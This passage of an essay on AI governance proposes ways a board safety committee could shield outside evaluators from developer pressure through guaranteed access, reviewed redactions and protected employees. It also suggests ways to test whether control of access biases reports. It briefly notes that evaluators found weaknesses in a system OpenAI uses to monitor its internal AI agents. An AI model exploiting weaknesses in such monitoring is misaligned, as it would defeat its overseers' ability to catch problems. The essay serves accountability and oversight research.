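A safety committee that chose and paid an evaluator could still get a weak report if management decided what the evaluator saw. The contract described earlier, with its list of models and deadlines for answers, would help with the current assessment, but the evaluator would still fear losing the next one.

The committee could deal with that by promising access to every frontier model for, say, two years, whatever the evaluator reported. Management could suspend access after a security breach, but only until the committee had met to consider it. The promise should cover free tokens as well.

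Management would also need the committee's permission to drop any part of an assessment. Anthropic might have had a good reason for ending METR's check on computing power, such as having too few staff to prepare the data. Under this rule, it would have had to give that reason in writing to directors who could refuse, and METR could have published the committee's decision.

Management could mark and explain each redaction it wanted, and the committee could have an independent technical adviser settle any dispute. The adviser wouldn't need to check every redaction. Suppose management makes 50 and 10 of them are unjustified. An adviser who checks 10 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one unjustified redaction. If finding one led the adviser to check the other 40, management would have good reason to be careful.

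The committee could also let a second evaluator read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it agrees with the first. This wouldn't reveal any more trade secrets to competitors, but readers would no longer have to rely on one organization's judgment.

Finally, employees would need permission to answer an evaluator's questions without asking management first. A committee could require the written rules that Korbak and colleagues asked for, and also review any proposal to dismiss or discipline someone who had recently worked with an evaluator. It shouldn't protect an employee who leaked secrets, but it should see the evidence before the employee is dismissed. The three researchers could write to OpenAI's committee only after they had lost their jobs.

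These powers would make the committee much stronger than under any terms OpenAI or Anthropic has announced, but they wouldn't give anyone outside the company a right to the evidence. Directors have their own reasons to protect trade secrets, so a committee might approve every redaction Anthropic made. Only a law, or an agreement the company couldn't easily withdraw from, would let a regulator overrule the committee.

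### What would show that access is leverage?

The public record contains no clear case of a developer cutting an evaluator's access because of a bad report. There are at least two cases of the opposite. METR criticized Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and Anthropic later gave it much deeper access. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, as Bot Mutiny also records. The next month, OpenAI chose METR for its pilot.

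Both cases are less reassuring than they look. In the May review, METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". But other evidence persuaded METR that the risk was very low, so it accepted the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic. And both developers extended METR's access when AI incidents had put them under heavy public pressure to let evaluators in. They might behave differently under less pressure.

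The lack of cases in which developers punished evaluators by withdrawing access is weak evidence that control of access doesn't influence evaluators. If evaluators soften their reports whenever they fear losing access, developers will never need to take it away. Researchers would have to study what the reports say as well as whether evaluators kept their access.

A check for retaliation could start with a record of every assessment: which models the evaluator saw, how long it had, which requests the developer refused and how critical the report was. If access shrank more often after harsh reports than after mild ones, that would suggest retaliation. A developer might also tighten access for everyone after a security breach, so the fairest comparison would be with other evaluators at the same developer over the same months. Transluce has promised to publish its refused requests, which would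 provide some of this information, but one six-week pilot won't reveal a pattern.

If more evaluators kept their drafts, an independent reader could check whether they softened their conclusions while negotiating their next assessment. The reader shouldn't know which drafts were written during negotiations. METR published both its original May review and a version updated to reflect changes Anthropic planned to make to its own report, so readers can compare METR's views before and after.

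Another test is to have an expert with access to the full text, including the redactions, sort the passages by how much technical detail they contain and whether they make the developer look good or bad. If the developer redacted 60% of the unflattering passages but only 20% of equally technical flattering ones, trade secrets would be a poor explanation for the difference. Anthropic could allow this check on METR's November report without publishing the redacted text.

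For now, the evidence that choosing and paying an assessor can bias a report is stronger than the evidence that controlling access can. Researchers have run experiments on hiring and payment, but nobody seems to have randomly varied whether an assessor expects to be given access again. That doesn't make access less important to evaluators such as METR, which has already given up developers' fees but still needs access to their models. At Accenture, which is paid by Anthropic and works inside its offices, a committee would have to deal with both payment and access.
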